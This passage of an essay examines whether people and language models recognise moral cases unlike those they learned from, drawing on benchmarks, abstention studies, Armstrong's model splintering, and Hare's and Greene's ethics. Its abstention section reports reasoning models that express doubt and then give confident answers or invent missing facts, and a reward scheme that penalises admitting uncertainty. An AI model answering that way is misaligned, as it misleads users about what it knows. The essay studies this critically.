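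Rozumnyi's experiment with names suggests that this failure is sometimes easier to fix than it looks, since those models could tell the foreign objects apart once they had the right alternatives to compare. Similarly, the keeper may know that his friend has gone mad but fail to connect this with the request until someone asks, "What if the owner isn't in his right mind?" Lee and Kang's result is a reason to collect such questions from many kinds of failure. A person who has been cheated twice by men claiming to be old friends may become very good at spotting a third impostor but no better at noticing that a friend is ill.

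People can also seek more information, whereas these detectors have to score the input they receive. Nora, for example, can call Paul and ask whether he still wants his tomatoes watered.

The comparison between machine learning and moral intuition is limited by the need for labels. To measure a detector's AUROC, researchers have to know which inputs are foreign to the training data, and even in machine learning they sometimes get this wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector that scored 0.326, worse than guessing, because the model had trained on the test's "foreign" class. After a correction, the detector scored 0.911 on the same class. Nobody could make that correction for a person, because nobody has a list of the cases that formed that person's sense of honesty.

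The right verdicts are even harder to agree on. Rozumnyi's annotators gave up on 980 of their 2,597 photographs, though a better picture or a fish expert might have settled many of those. A clearer picture of what Mark and Julie did would not settle whether it was wrong. Researchers could still build a small test from cases where hardly anyone disputes the answer, such as the weapons and the dead tomatoes. But a detector's performance on those cases would reveal little about its performance on disputed ones, just as success with plants reveals little about success with Denison barbs.

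Another difference is that these detectors look for unusual inputs, which a network may still answer correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting errors and detecting foreign inputs as separate problems. In 111 of the 264 combinations that Yu and colleagues tested, the networks predicted the properties of the "foreign" materials at least as accurately as those of the familiar ones. In the other 153, detectors based on distance or density tended to do better when the loss of accuracy was larger. But nobody could have known in advance which combinations would have the largest losses, because measuring the loss requires the true properties of the foreign materials.

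A moral detector of the same kind would therefore raise a false alarm over the thief with the strange device and miss the small convenience that slightly harms millions of people. To catch the second case, it would have to track how many people the act affects, and someone would first have to realize that the number matters.

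## Language models facing moral cases unlike those they were trained on

Whether a moral case is novel depends on what the person or model judging it has learned from. A large language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Few people have had to choose whom a runaway trolley will kill, but philosophers, psychologists and internet users have written about that choice for decades, so it is common in the text that models learn from.

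Even absurd versions of the trolley problem may appear in a model's training data. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) describes a series of dilemmas in which the trolley threatens five lobsters, five sentient robots or someone's best friend, or rolls on forever because of a construction error. The series comes from a popular online game that shows how other players voted, so the training data may also include the public's answers.

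Some cases that are ordinary for people may be new to a model. For example, a hospice nurse learns from families' faces and silences, and little of that is written down. A model's own position is also unusual. It can recommend the same risky diet to a million people in a week, while most of the advice in its training data came from people whose words reached far fewer.

### Exceptions and ambiguous cases

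In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested models on something close to Hare's problem by asking whether it was acceptable to break a rule in particular circumstances. One rule was not to cut in line. Most people think cutting in line is sometimes acceptable, so a model that had learned only the rule would get the exceptions wrong.

Jin and colleagues improved a model's answers by first having it answer questions about what the rule was for and who would be worse off or better off if someone broke it. With this method, the model beat seven existing models by 6.2 percent on F1, a measure that combines two kinds of error. The questions resemble the check Nora made after the hailstorm, but the researchers supplied them for every case, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would identify the cases that needed them.

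Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested 28 models on a different kind of hard case in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their dataset, MoralChoice, includes 680 dilemmas on which human annotators disagreed, such as whether to help a dying parent commit suicide, as well as cases with a clear answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, although some had firm preferences in those too.

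That uncertainty is useful, but it concerns a case's ambiguity rather than its novelty. People have argued about assisted suicide for centuries, and a model's training data includes many of their arguments. The request for the mad friend's weapons is hardly ambiguous once someone notices the friend's condition.

### Altered dilemmas

A more direct test takes a well-known case and changes the fact the usual answer depends on. For example, the trolley might be heading toward five people who are already dead, with one living person on the other track. Pulling the lever would kill that person and save no one, so a model that chooses to pull it has answered the standard version of the case.

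Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*. In a standard medical ethics case, parents refuse a lifesaving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds, and the doctors must decide whether to override them. According to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of the researchers work, the researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding a refusal that was no longer in the case. The researchers ran each question ten times on seven models. They report that models often "revert to responses rooted in familiar associations" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2025).

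This is an unusual missed case. The man with the weapons failed to think of his friend's sanity, but the models were told of the parents' consent and answered as if they hadn't been. Churchland's account of trained networks would predict this, since nearly everything else in the story matches the standard case.

A more charitable explanation is that a model may treat an odd detail in a famous case as a mistake by the person asking. The text that models learn from contains many mistakes, and helpful readers often correct them without comment. Treating odd details this way would be sensible if most of them were mistakes, but it would still be dangerous in a hospital, where the detail may be the most important fact about the patient.

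The same weakness appears outside ethics. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) altered well-known riddles and logic puzzles to make them trivial, and models often gave confident wrong answers. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared models with people on questions that look like riddles but don't require clever thinking. The format led models to use the wrong strategy, and they overgeneralized in ways that people did not. The researchers have not yet identified which features of the format cause the error.

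Rewording a dilemma can greatly change a model's answers even if the facts stay the same. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested several OpenAI models on four wordings of the footbridge dilemma. With the original wording, o3-mini answered yes to pushing the man 2 percent of the time and o3 5 percent. With a wording the researchers call "described", the figures were 71 and 43 percent. Part of the difference arises because these models often refused to answer the original wording. Still, a person who saw only one version would get a misleading idea of what the model "believes" about pushing.

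Models have become better at altered puzzles since developers began training them to reason at length before answering. The models in the medical test have since been replaced, so its error rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* suggests that the problem still existed in June 2026.

### Does moral training carry over to new cases?

Two studies appear to reach different conclusions about whether a model can learn a moral principle from examples and apply it elsewhere. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* that models improve on moral tasks mainly because the test cases resemble the training cases. An and Du (2026) report in *MoralReason* that a model trained to follow a moral theory applied it to dilemmas it was not trained on.

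Liu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to sort situations by *moral foundation*, Jonathan Haidt's term for a basic moral concern such as care, fairness or authority. Situations that share a foundation may have little else in common. For example, kicking a child out of his own birthday party and hiding one's marijuana use from one's mother both come under authority in their data. When the researchers increased the training examples from 1,000 to 210,000, BERT's accuracy on new examples hardly improved, while its accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones rose steadily toward 100 percent.

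They took this as evidence that BERT could not infer the moral concern behind a situation from its wording. They ruled out task difficulty as the main cause, partly because BERT reached nearly perfect accuracy on some of its training data. But networks can memorize inconsistent labels, and reasonable people might disagree about whether the birthday party is a matter of care or fairness, so some of the shortfall may come from the labels.

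The researchers then trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write a moral judgment of a situation or a rule of thumb about it. They tested the role of similarity as follows:

1. Take a test situation and a random sample of training cases.
2. Give each training case a score. The score is the similarity between the model's internal activity for the two situations, multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the training case's own judgment.
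3. Find how probable the model considers that same judgment for the test situation.
4. Count a success if the higher-scoring half of the training cases has the higher average probability in step 3.

Chance alone would produce success about half the time. The actual rates were between 91 and 99.8 percent.

These figures are less decisive than they look, because the score in step 2 multiplies a training case's similarity to the test situation by the probability the model gives to that case's judgment. Suppose two training cases both have a similarity of 0.5. One carries a very common judgment, "it's wrong", with a probability of 0.9, and the other carries a rare judgment with a probability of 0.2. Their scores are 0.45 and 0.10. The model will probably also rate "it's wrong" as the likelier judgment of the test situation, simply because it is common. The procedure would count this as evidence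 for similarity, even though the two cases are equally similar. The figures are also less decisive because even a person with an excellent grasp of ethics would usually judge similar situations alike.

An and Du had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through the 680 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice as a utilitarian, as someone who puts duties first, and as someone concerned with good character, and record which option each would choose. The choices differed on 171 dilemmas. An and Du then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each theory, using 119 of these dilemmas for training and keeping 50 for testing.

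The model wrote four answers to a dilemma at a time, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the option that fit the theory and lost 1 point for choosing the other. It also earned up to 2 points for using words typical of the theory. The test prompts did not mention any theory.

| Theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
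| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Duty-based | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Character-based | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The first two results show a real change in how the model answers new dilemmas, but the scale exaggerates its size. For each theory, An and Du compute the share of its preferred options that the model chooses. They then divide each share by a constant, τ, and apply the softmax function, which makes the three scores add up to 1. A small τ turns small differences into large ones. If τ is 0.1, for example, shares of 50, 50 and 60 percent become scores of about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, almost the same as the scores before training. An and Du also picked each model's best point in training by its performance on the test dilemmas. The duty-based model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

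The model may also have learned a shortcut based on the order of the options. Claude labeled the first of the two options as the duty-based choice in 75 percent of dilemmas and as the utilitarian choice in 59 percent. That gap comes entirely from dilemmas on which the two theories disagree, which are the ones An and Du used. In those dilemmas, the second option was more often the utilitarian one, so a model that learned to prefer it would have moved toward the utilitarian answers without weighing consequences.

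The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An and Du call their test dilemmas "out-of-distribution", but mean only that the model had not trained on those particular dilemmas. The test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training ones and had the same format and kind of labels. Similarity between the two sets could explain much of the success, as Liu and colleagues would expect. To find out whether a model has learned a principle, researchers need cases where applying the principle gives a different answer from following the most similar training cases, such as the case where the parents have already accepted the transfusion.

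An and Du's scoring deducted 3 points for an answer that made no clear choice, but only 1 for a wrong choice. Training a model this way strongly discourages it from answering, "This case is unusual, and I don't know what to do."

### Noticing what matters

Most moral tests give a model a short story in which nearly every detail is relevant. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that the writer of such a story has already done much of the moral work by selecting the facts that matter. They ran one experiment with such stories and another in which the important facts were harder to spot.

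The first used twelve stories from published research. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 and a group of ordinary people answered the same five questions about each story: which features were morally relevant, how to weigh them, why each mattered, what judgment they reached, and what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

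The researchers converted these comparisons into a score, β, for each model, with the human answers set at 0. The chance that a model's answer beats a human one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). On identifying relevant features, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33, so its answers beat the human ones about 58 percent of the time. Four of the six models did significantly better than the human answers on this question, and no model did significantly worse on any question.

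The second experiment drew on 351 unpublished stories about everyday life. The researchers chose 30, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and asked a moral philosopher to pick the best 12. This time three models did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from a β of 0.14 to −0.35, so its chance of beating a human answer dropped from about 53 to 41 percent. GPT-4o and o1 lost their earlier advantage over the human answers, and Llama 3.3 again did about as well as them. The judges did not prefer professional philosophers' answers to those of ordinary people.

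The drop is modest. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers used the best human answer to each story but the first answer from each model. The judges may also have responded to style. The models may have done worse because the second set of stories was new to them, or because it had fewer verbal cues and more irrelevant detail. A third set, with new stories written in the old style, would help to separate these explanations.

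The question about missing information comes closest to testing whether respondents recognize their own limits. Four models beat the human answers on it in the first experiment, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash had a notable advantage in the second. Even that result shows only that a model can list useful questions when asked to, whereas nobody prompted the man with the weapons to ask what else he needed to know.

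*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), a later study, is more favorable to models. It compared the considerations that people and eleven models thought relevant to moral cases, and found that the models covered most of what people had named. The researchers then examined the 100 cases, out of 500, that seemed to have the most points raised only by people. Even there, they counted 5,748 points that only a model had raised and 2,542 that only people had, or about five versus about two per model per case. Models were especially likely to add points about uncertainty and the limits of one's own perspective, with 829 raised only by a model and 285 only by people.

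A long list of considerations has some value as a safeguard. If a model routinely mentions the owner's state of mind when someone asks for weapons back, it will mention it when the owner has gone mad. But if the model attaches the same caution to every case, the user can't tell from it which cases are unusual.

### When models decline to answer

*Abstention* is a response that withholds a definite answer, for example by admitting ignorance or asking for a missing fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One question is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. The researchers also included the ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice and counted abstention as the right response.

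Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and training models to reason step by step made them worse. Qwen 2.5 abstained on 71 percent of the questions where it should have, but s1.1, a version trained for reasoning, did so on 43 percent. For Llama 3.3 and its reasoning version, the figures were 66 and 46 percent. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a confident final answer. They sometimes made up the fact missing from the question. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reasoning training caused this, because it rewards definite answers.

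*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models went on to answer problems even when their internal activity indicated that the problems had no solution. Like the image models that could tell a Denison barb from an electric ray once someone supplied the right names, they had information that their usual procedure did not use.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on nonexistent terms and entities. The models made something up 33.4 percent of the time when asked what such a thing meant, but 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether it existed. A user with a moral question might likewise do better to ask whether anything about the case makes the usual answer unreliable before asking what to do. However, *PhantomBench* did not test moral questions, and the models that abstained most on imaginary things also tended to abstain more on real ones.

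Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested much newer models. They wrote two versions of each of 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. One version included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with an additional wrong answer. Models could abstain in both. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Abstained with the correct answer present | Abstained with it removed |
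|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Astra abstained nearly as often when the correct answer was present as when it was removed, so its high rate in the right-hand column is not evidence that it was excellent at noticing a missing answer. Across all eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of 5 percentage points, and the change was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1.

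The published rates imply that when the correct answer was present and Astra chose to answer, it was right about 92 percent of the time, so it seems to have been good at selecting questions it could answer. But it did not reliably detect when the correct answer was missing. It picked a wrong answer in 26 percent of those trials, compared with about 3 percent when the correct answer was present. Models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

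### Whether any test shows recognition

None of these experiments shows a model recognizing that a moral case is novel. The studies of altered dilemmas check whether the model's answer is right, and *AbstentionBench* checks whether the model withholds an answer when people disagree. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) comes closer to finding a warning sign, because it found that models' internal activity represents the tension between two moral concerns in a dilemma. But Hare already expected people to notice conflicts between principles, and the harder cases are those that involve no conflict.

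A right answer is weak evidence that a model recognized a case as unusual. A model will probably answer that the man should keep his friend's weapons, because its training data included Plato and centuries of commentary on him. Even when a case is new, the ordinary response may be correct. A model can also recognize that a case is unusual and then reason badly about it.

A better test would use pairs of newly written cases that differ in one background condition. In one version of Nora's story, hail destroys the tomatoes, and in the other it rains lightly. Researchers could ask what Nora should do without hinting that anything might be wrong. They would count how often a model's answers to the hail version mention that the usual reason for keeping the promise no longer applies, and how often its answers to the rain version raise the same doubt. This would measure both missed cases and false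 alarms. The test would cover only conditions that the researchers had thought of, and the cases would have to stay out of later models' training data.

### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has argued that capable AI systems will themselves create new moral cases, adding to those that have so far come from researchers or ordinary life. People form preferences about situations they know, using concepts whose features occur together in those situations. A powerful system pursuing a goal will change the world and try options nobody has tried, so features that always went together may occur separately. Armstrong calls this *model splintering*.

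Suppose the managers of a retirement home ask a system to make the residents less lonely. Until now, residents who felt less lonely had usually had more visits from people who cared about them. The system provides artificial companions so agreeable that the residents stop wanting their families to come. More data about what people wanted in the past won't settle whether these residents are still lonely, because nobody had to distinguish feeling less lonely from having visits.

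Searching for good options makes a system more likely to meet cases unlike those it was trained on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has learned to predict human approval and greatly overrates one option in 1,000. If it considers ten ordinary options, it will probably meet none that it greatly overrates. If it searches through 10,000 and takes the one with the highest predicted approval, about ten will be greatly overrated, and it will probably choose one of those.

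One reply is that people can form new preferences when they need to. The managers could describe the companions to residents and their families before introducing them. That works if the system notices the question is open and people have time to think. It works less well if the system shapes their opinions by how it describes the choice, or if it acts first and residents judge the result after they have grown attached to it. A second reply is that developers could confine systems to familiar methods. This would avoid many surprises but give up many of the benefits people want from capable systems.

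### What developers tell their models

Developers also tell models how to act in situations that no rule covers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, on the grounds that rules fail to anticipate every situation and can do harm when followed where they no longer serve their purpose. The main exception is a short list of absolute prohibitions, which Claude is supposed to follow even when it can't immediately answer an argument against them.

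Under the constitution, Claude may reach unconventional conclusions in discussion but should act in conventional, expected ways by default. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should take that as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. Hare's warning about "cooked" thinking supports this advice, as does Varner's view that no doctor in a real hospital would know enough to justify killing one patient to save five. But the advice offers less help when conventional values conflict, as when returning a friend's property would mean giving weapons to a madman.

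The constitution explicitly treats memory and continuity as a new case for Claude, and encourages it to think about them afresh instead of assuming that its situation mirrors a human's. People learned to fear death while having one body and one continuous life, and those conditions may not hold for a program that can run in many copies.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It made faithfulness to human intent the foundation and placed four other values alongside it, including honesty and care. Instructions are normally the best evidence of what people want, and the company expects more capable models to use judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. That judgment has to stay within firm limits, as it does at Anthropic.

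The two companies give their models different guidance for unfamiliar cases. Suppose Paul had asked an AI system instead of Nora to have his tomatoes watered every evening. A system that looks for the intent behind the instruction would infer after the hailstorm that Paul wanted live plants, so it would stop the watering and tell him. A system that relies on widely shared values would probably do the same, because people expect someone who has taken on a job to report that it has become pointless. At the retirement home, the residents and managers may have no settled intent about artificial companions, and society has no convention about them either. Both kinds of guidance would then favor asking people before going ahead. But the system would first have to detect that "less lonely" no longer had a clear meaning, and its measure of loneliness might show only improvement.

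## What to do with a warning

If the retirement home's system flagged the plan for artificial companions as an unusual case, the managers would still have to decide whether to believe the warning and what to do about it. Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when out-of-range cases are rare. And someone with good reason to doubt an intuition may have nothing better to replace it with.

### How often a warning is right

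Suppose that 1 moral case in 200 is out of range, and that a detector flags 90 percent of those cases and 5 percent of the ordinary ones. (Nobody knows the real figures for any moral warning sign.) Among 4,000 cases, 20 are out of range, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 199 of the 3,980 ordinary cases. Only 18 of its 217 warnings, about 8 percent, are correct.

Such a warning is still useful, because it raises the chance that a case is out of range from 0.5 percent to about 8 percent. But a person who stops to think at every warning will find nothing wrong about eleven times out of twelve, and may soon start ignoring the warnings.

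A second opinion helps if it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. Suppose a person takes each flagged case to a friend who is as accurate as the detector, and acts only if the friend is worried too. The friend will flag about 16 of the 18 out-of-range cases and 10 of the 199 false alarms, so about 62 percent of the remaining warnings are correct. But together they miss four of the 20 out-of-range cases, while the detector alone misses two. A friend with the same upbringing would tend to make the same mistakes and help much less.

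The share of correct warnings also depends on how fast conditions are changing. If 1 case in 20 is out of range, as might happen on a hospital ward that has just installed its first ventilators, 49 percent of the same detector's warnings are correct.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, a researcher at IBM, worked out when a program that recognizes patterns should decline to answer, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let *p* be the chance that the program's answer is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of declining. Answering costs *pL* on average, so the program should decline when

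*p* > *c* / *L*.

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, the program should decline whenever the chance of error exceeds the penalty for declining. No other rule with the same error rate declines less often. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021) explains that researchers usually fix the penalty for declining in advance and make it lower than the penalty for a mistake. Otherwise the program would never have a reason to decline.

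To apply the rule to a learned moral response, suppose the response is wrong in every out-of-range case and right in all others. With the first detector, the chance of error is about 8 percent after a warning and 0.05 percent without one. The table uses invented numbers for how bad each outcome is when someone can either return a thing at once or check on its owner first.

| What the owner wants back | Cost of checking | Cost of a mistake | Check if the chance of error exceeds | After a warning | Without a warning |
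|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A book | 1 | 10 | 10% | Return it | Return it |
| A car | 1 | 100 | 1% | Check | Return it |
| Weapons | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | Check | Check |
| Weapons, with robbers at the owner's door | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20% | Return them | Return them |

The warning changes the decision only for the car. A mistake about the book matters too little to justify checking. With the weapons, the keeper should check on the owner every time because a mistake would matter so much, as surgical teams confirm a patient's identity before every operation. When robbers are at the door, the owner may die if the keeper delays, so the keeper should follow his learned response despite the warning.

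Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how often the program declines at each threshold. If the program answers 100 more questions when the threshold rises from 10 to 12 percent, about 11 of those answers will be wrong. The method requires no answer key, which would make it attractive for ethics, but the probabilities must be accurate.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each category, an approach that showed advantages in tests on remote-sensing images. Such errors are a serious problem for moral judgment, because people's confidence is a poor guide to whether a case is out of range. A man who puts his chance of error at one in a million because he feels certain will hardly ever stop to check. But if he knows that he has often misjudged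 questions about money and seldom questions about cruelty, he can use a rough version of separate thresholds by taking weaker warnings seriously when money is involved.

Chow's rule also assumes that declining has a known cost. A program that declines can pass the case to a person, but a person who sets an intuition aside usually has to reason about the case himself, and may still get it wrong. If *q* is the chance that his reasoning goes wrong, stopping to think costs *c* + *qL*, and he should do it only if

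*p* − *q* > *c* / *L*.

If his reasoning is no more reliable than his intuition, he loses time and gains nothing. Much of the disagreement about Hare's and Greene's advice is over how large *q* is.

### McDonough's dilemma for Hare

Hare expected people to leave the intuitive level only rarely. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that this puts him in a dilemma. If novel cases and conflicts between rules are common, people must think critically far more often than Hare allows, and utilitarian calculation will spread throughout moral life. If such cases are rare, people must settle nearly everything with simple learned rules that are too crude for the job.

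McDonough shows how crude rules can be with the example of a judge who dismissed a child's testimony at a sexual assault trial. When asked how often the abuse happened, the child had answered, "Millions of times." Ignoring exaggerated testimony is usually a good rule, but judges presumably learn it mostly from adult witnesses. A small child may exaggerate a number while telling the truth about everything else.

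McDonough also returns to Hare's father, who has to choose between taking his children on a picnic and showing a friend from Australia around. Following the philosopher J. O. Urmson, McDonough finds it absurd to call this a conflict between rules, since nobody has a strict rule about showing friends around. The father can consider how disappointed the children will be and whether the picnic could wait until tomorrow, without picking a rule arbitrarily or calculating everyone's preferences. Hare later conceded that people would end up applying utilitarian thinking "to pretty well all our acts to some degree".

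McDonough thinks that frequent critical thinking would leave people with a divided mind, which is what "schizophrenic" loosely means in the title. In an example that Hare took from Williams, a man who has escaped from a burning aircraft can rescue either his son or a surgeon who could save many of the injured. Hare replies that the man is unlikely to know enough to be sure that rescuing the surgeon is best, and that he will probably save his son because he was rightly brought up to put family first. But if he did have all the facts, he would conclude afterwards, through critical thinking, that he had done wrong. He would have to follow the rule of putting family first wholeheartedly while regarding it as a useful fiction.

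McDonough makes a good case that everyday morality takes more judgment than Hare's picture of rules suggests. But many of the examples are complicated but not new. Parents have always had to divide their time between children and friends, and an experienced father may do it well without any theory. McDonough offers much less evidence about how often people meet new cases, beyond remarking that a set of principles would have to be "fantastically diverse" to avoid unanticipated problems.

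The base-rate calculation supports McDonough in a different way. The first detector flags about 5 percent of all cases. Someone who makes 20 moral decisions a day would therefore stop to think roughly once a day, although a real out-of-range case would occur only once every ten days. So even if Hare was right that such cases are rare, people who can't recognize them reliably will have to think critically much more often than the cases occur.

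### Trained judgment and Hare's reply

McDonough's own remedy comes from Aristotle, who on this reading treated rules as crutches for beginners. Mature people rely on *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, a trained ability to see what matters in a particular situation. Their habits give them an outline of the situation, and they use judgment to fill in the details and sometimes correct the outline. McDonough complains that Hare's critical thinker instead discards the outline and starts again with a different method. For the Aristotelian, the general good is one consideration to weigh against others, such as friendship and family. Children learn to weigh these from detailed examples in life and literature more than from precepts.

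Practical wisdom would probably serve the father in Oxford well. It is less clear how it helps in an out-of-range case, because practical wisdom is also trained on a limited range of cases. A wise man who has never known anyone to go mad may see only an old friend asking for his own property. Reading widely would help him, since a student of Plato has already read about the mad friend. But if Hare was right that novels make unusual cases look common, a reader may also learn to see exceptions where there are none.

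Hare's reply to the charge that people would have to think critically all the time is that they may often have reason to think critically without having reason to do it on the spot. They can wait for what Hare called a "cool hour". McDonough compares this to tennis players, who react instinctively during a match and study the video afterwards. How much people should trust their reasoning under pressure depends on how well they know their own weaknesses, above all their tendency to "cook" that reasoning in their own favor.

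Motivated reasoning makes *q* larger, especially when a warning is convenient. A keeper who has grown fond of his friend's sword may be quick to notice signs of madness, so he should demand stronger evidence for a warning that would excuse what he already wants to do. A weakness of the reply is that someone who reflects on a new moral case only afterwards may never get another chance at it, whereas tennis players will meet the same shot again.

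### Whether reasoning does better in new cases

Greene thinks that in unfamiliar\* cases reasoning is usually more reliable than intuition, because it can take account of a new fact at once. An angler new to sport fishing can't go by feel, but she can set a goal, work out which methods are likely to achieve it, and suppress the habits that would get in her way. Greene makes a similar point about a rat whose favorite food contains a slow poison. If the rat planned its actions from a model and understood English, it would stop eating once someone explained the danger, but a rat with only learned urges couldn't use the explanation.

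Greene concedes that every step of a plan is another opportunity for error. If each step of a ten-step argument is 95 percent reliable and errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 60 percent of the time. A new case can make this worse because the facts needed for the calculation may also be missing. For example, anyone working out the consequences of copying minds has to guess about beings that nobody has met.

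A critic may also object that reasoning needs premises, which people learn from the same upbringing as the intuitions they are trying to correct. Greene agrees that all moral judgment rests on some bare evaluation, such as "happiness is good". But he points out that this evaluation applies to a goal, while the aversion to pushing someone applies to a type of act. When circumstances change, a person with a goal can look for a different act that achieves it.

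This shows that reasoning is more flexible than a learned aversion, but it doesn't show that the goal is still good in the new case. At the retirement home, careful reasoning about how to make residents feel less lonely would only have led the managers to the artificial companions sooner.

### Lott on the step to consequentialism

Greene goes further and argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favors certain forms of *consequentialism*, the view that consequences alone ultimately decide what is right. Lott denies that cognitive science provides any clear route to this conclusion. The main example is the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that an intended harm is harder to justify than an equal harm that is merely foreseen. People's verdicts on trolley cases partly follow this doctrine, even if they have never heard of it. Greene infers that philosophers who defend it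 are only summarizing their intuitions.

Lott agrees that such a summary would be a poor defense, but says philosophers have offered better ones. Warren Quinn argued that someone who deliberately uses another person's harm treats the victim as material for his own plans. He thought free and equal people should not do this to one another, because each exists only for purposes he can share. If this defense succeeds, the doctrine is justified, whatever produces people's intuitions about trolleys. If every defense fails, people have reason to doubt the doctrine, and they could have discovered that without studying the brain.

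Someone might object that automatic processes also shape what seems reasonable to Quinn. Lott replies that the data don't show that these processes thoroughly shape arguments like Quinn's, which introduce new ideas instead of restating verdicts about cases.

Lott is right that reasoning slowly is different from counting consequences. A follower of Quinn can reason just as explicitly as a utilitarian. The psychology is also disputed. Dale and Gawronski note in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists have rejected Greene's theory of the two kinds of moral judgment on empirical grounds.

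People often have to act with only a partial defense of a principle, and evidence about how an intuition formed can then reasonably affect how much weight they give it. Lott allows that research may show that people's judgments depend partly on something they consider irrelevant, such as whether the killer uses his muscles. Someone who learns this about himself has reason to trust his verdict in the footbridge case less, though this doesn't prove that he should push.

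### Freiman's taxi driver

People who act on a false warning may replace a good intuition with a worse calculation. Freiman grants for the sake of argument that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but still defends intuition in personal conduct. In one example, a taxi passenger runs off without paying. People's anger at cheats probably developed in small groups whose members met repeatedly. The driver will never see this passenger again, so chasing him looks like a habit that no longer serves its purpose.

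Suppose, with invented figures, that a passenger runs off without paying a $20 fare, and recovering it would take $50 worth of the driver's time. The driver saves $30 by letting him go. Even a driver who cared only about the general good might keep working and give the extra money to charity, because one chase hardly affects what other passengers expect. But if every driver reasons this way, cheating will spread. If 1 passenger in 20 then runs off, a driver with 100 passengers a week loses $100. If angry drivers keep the figure at 1 in 1,000, each loses about $5 a week, including the time spent on chases. The anger still deters cheating in this new setting because cheats still expect someone to come after them.

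Freiman concludes that drivers need to believe that punishing cheats is right, not just useful. Greene had compared anger to an unstoppable robot that carries out a threat. A driver who regards his anger as a useful illusion can switch the robot off, because once the passenger has run, the threat has failed and carrying it out seems pointless. Freiman would therefore keep utilitarian reasoning out of this part of personal life and reserve it for designing institutions.

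That would make it harder for people to notice when an intuition really has stopped working. Some exceptions to a rule also do little harm. A driver who stops chasing passengers who haven't paid whenever the chase is too much trouble encourages people to cheat. If he stops because the passenger was rushing a bleeding child into a hospital, he encourages almost nobody, since few cheats could stage that. People can keep a rule for its own sake and still ask whether the conditions behind it hold.

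Freiman also warns against changing a shared rule on one's own, and compares moral rules to languages. In his example, two people get 10 points each if they both speak Esperanto and 8 each if they both speak English, but if only one of them switches language, both get nothing. Someone who decides that a shared rule is out of date therefore has reason to talk to others before dropping it.

### Delay, reversible choices and smaller steps

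A person who distrusts an intuition doesn't have to trust the calculation that opposes it. McDonough points out that Hare's critical thinking could approve of slavery if a large majority each gained a little from it. For example, if 1,000 owners gain 1 unit each and 10 slaves lose 50 each, the owners' gains outweigh the slaves' losses by 1,000 to 500. Greene answers such examples by asking whether anyone would choose to be a slave for half his life to own one for the other half. Presumably nobody would, which suggests that slavery never makes people happier overall in a realistic society.

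But Greene's question assumes one owner for each slave. With 100 owners to a slave, the equivalent offer is about nine and a half months of slavery in an 80-year life, in return for a hundredth share in a slave the rest of the time. Most people would probably refuse that too, though this is less obvious. If someone ever calculates that slavery is right, it is much more likely that they have made a mistake than that slavery is right.

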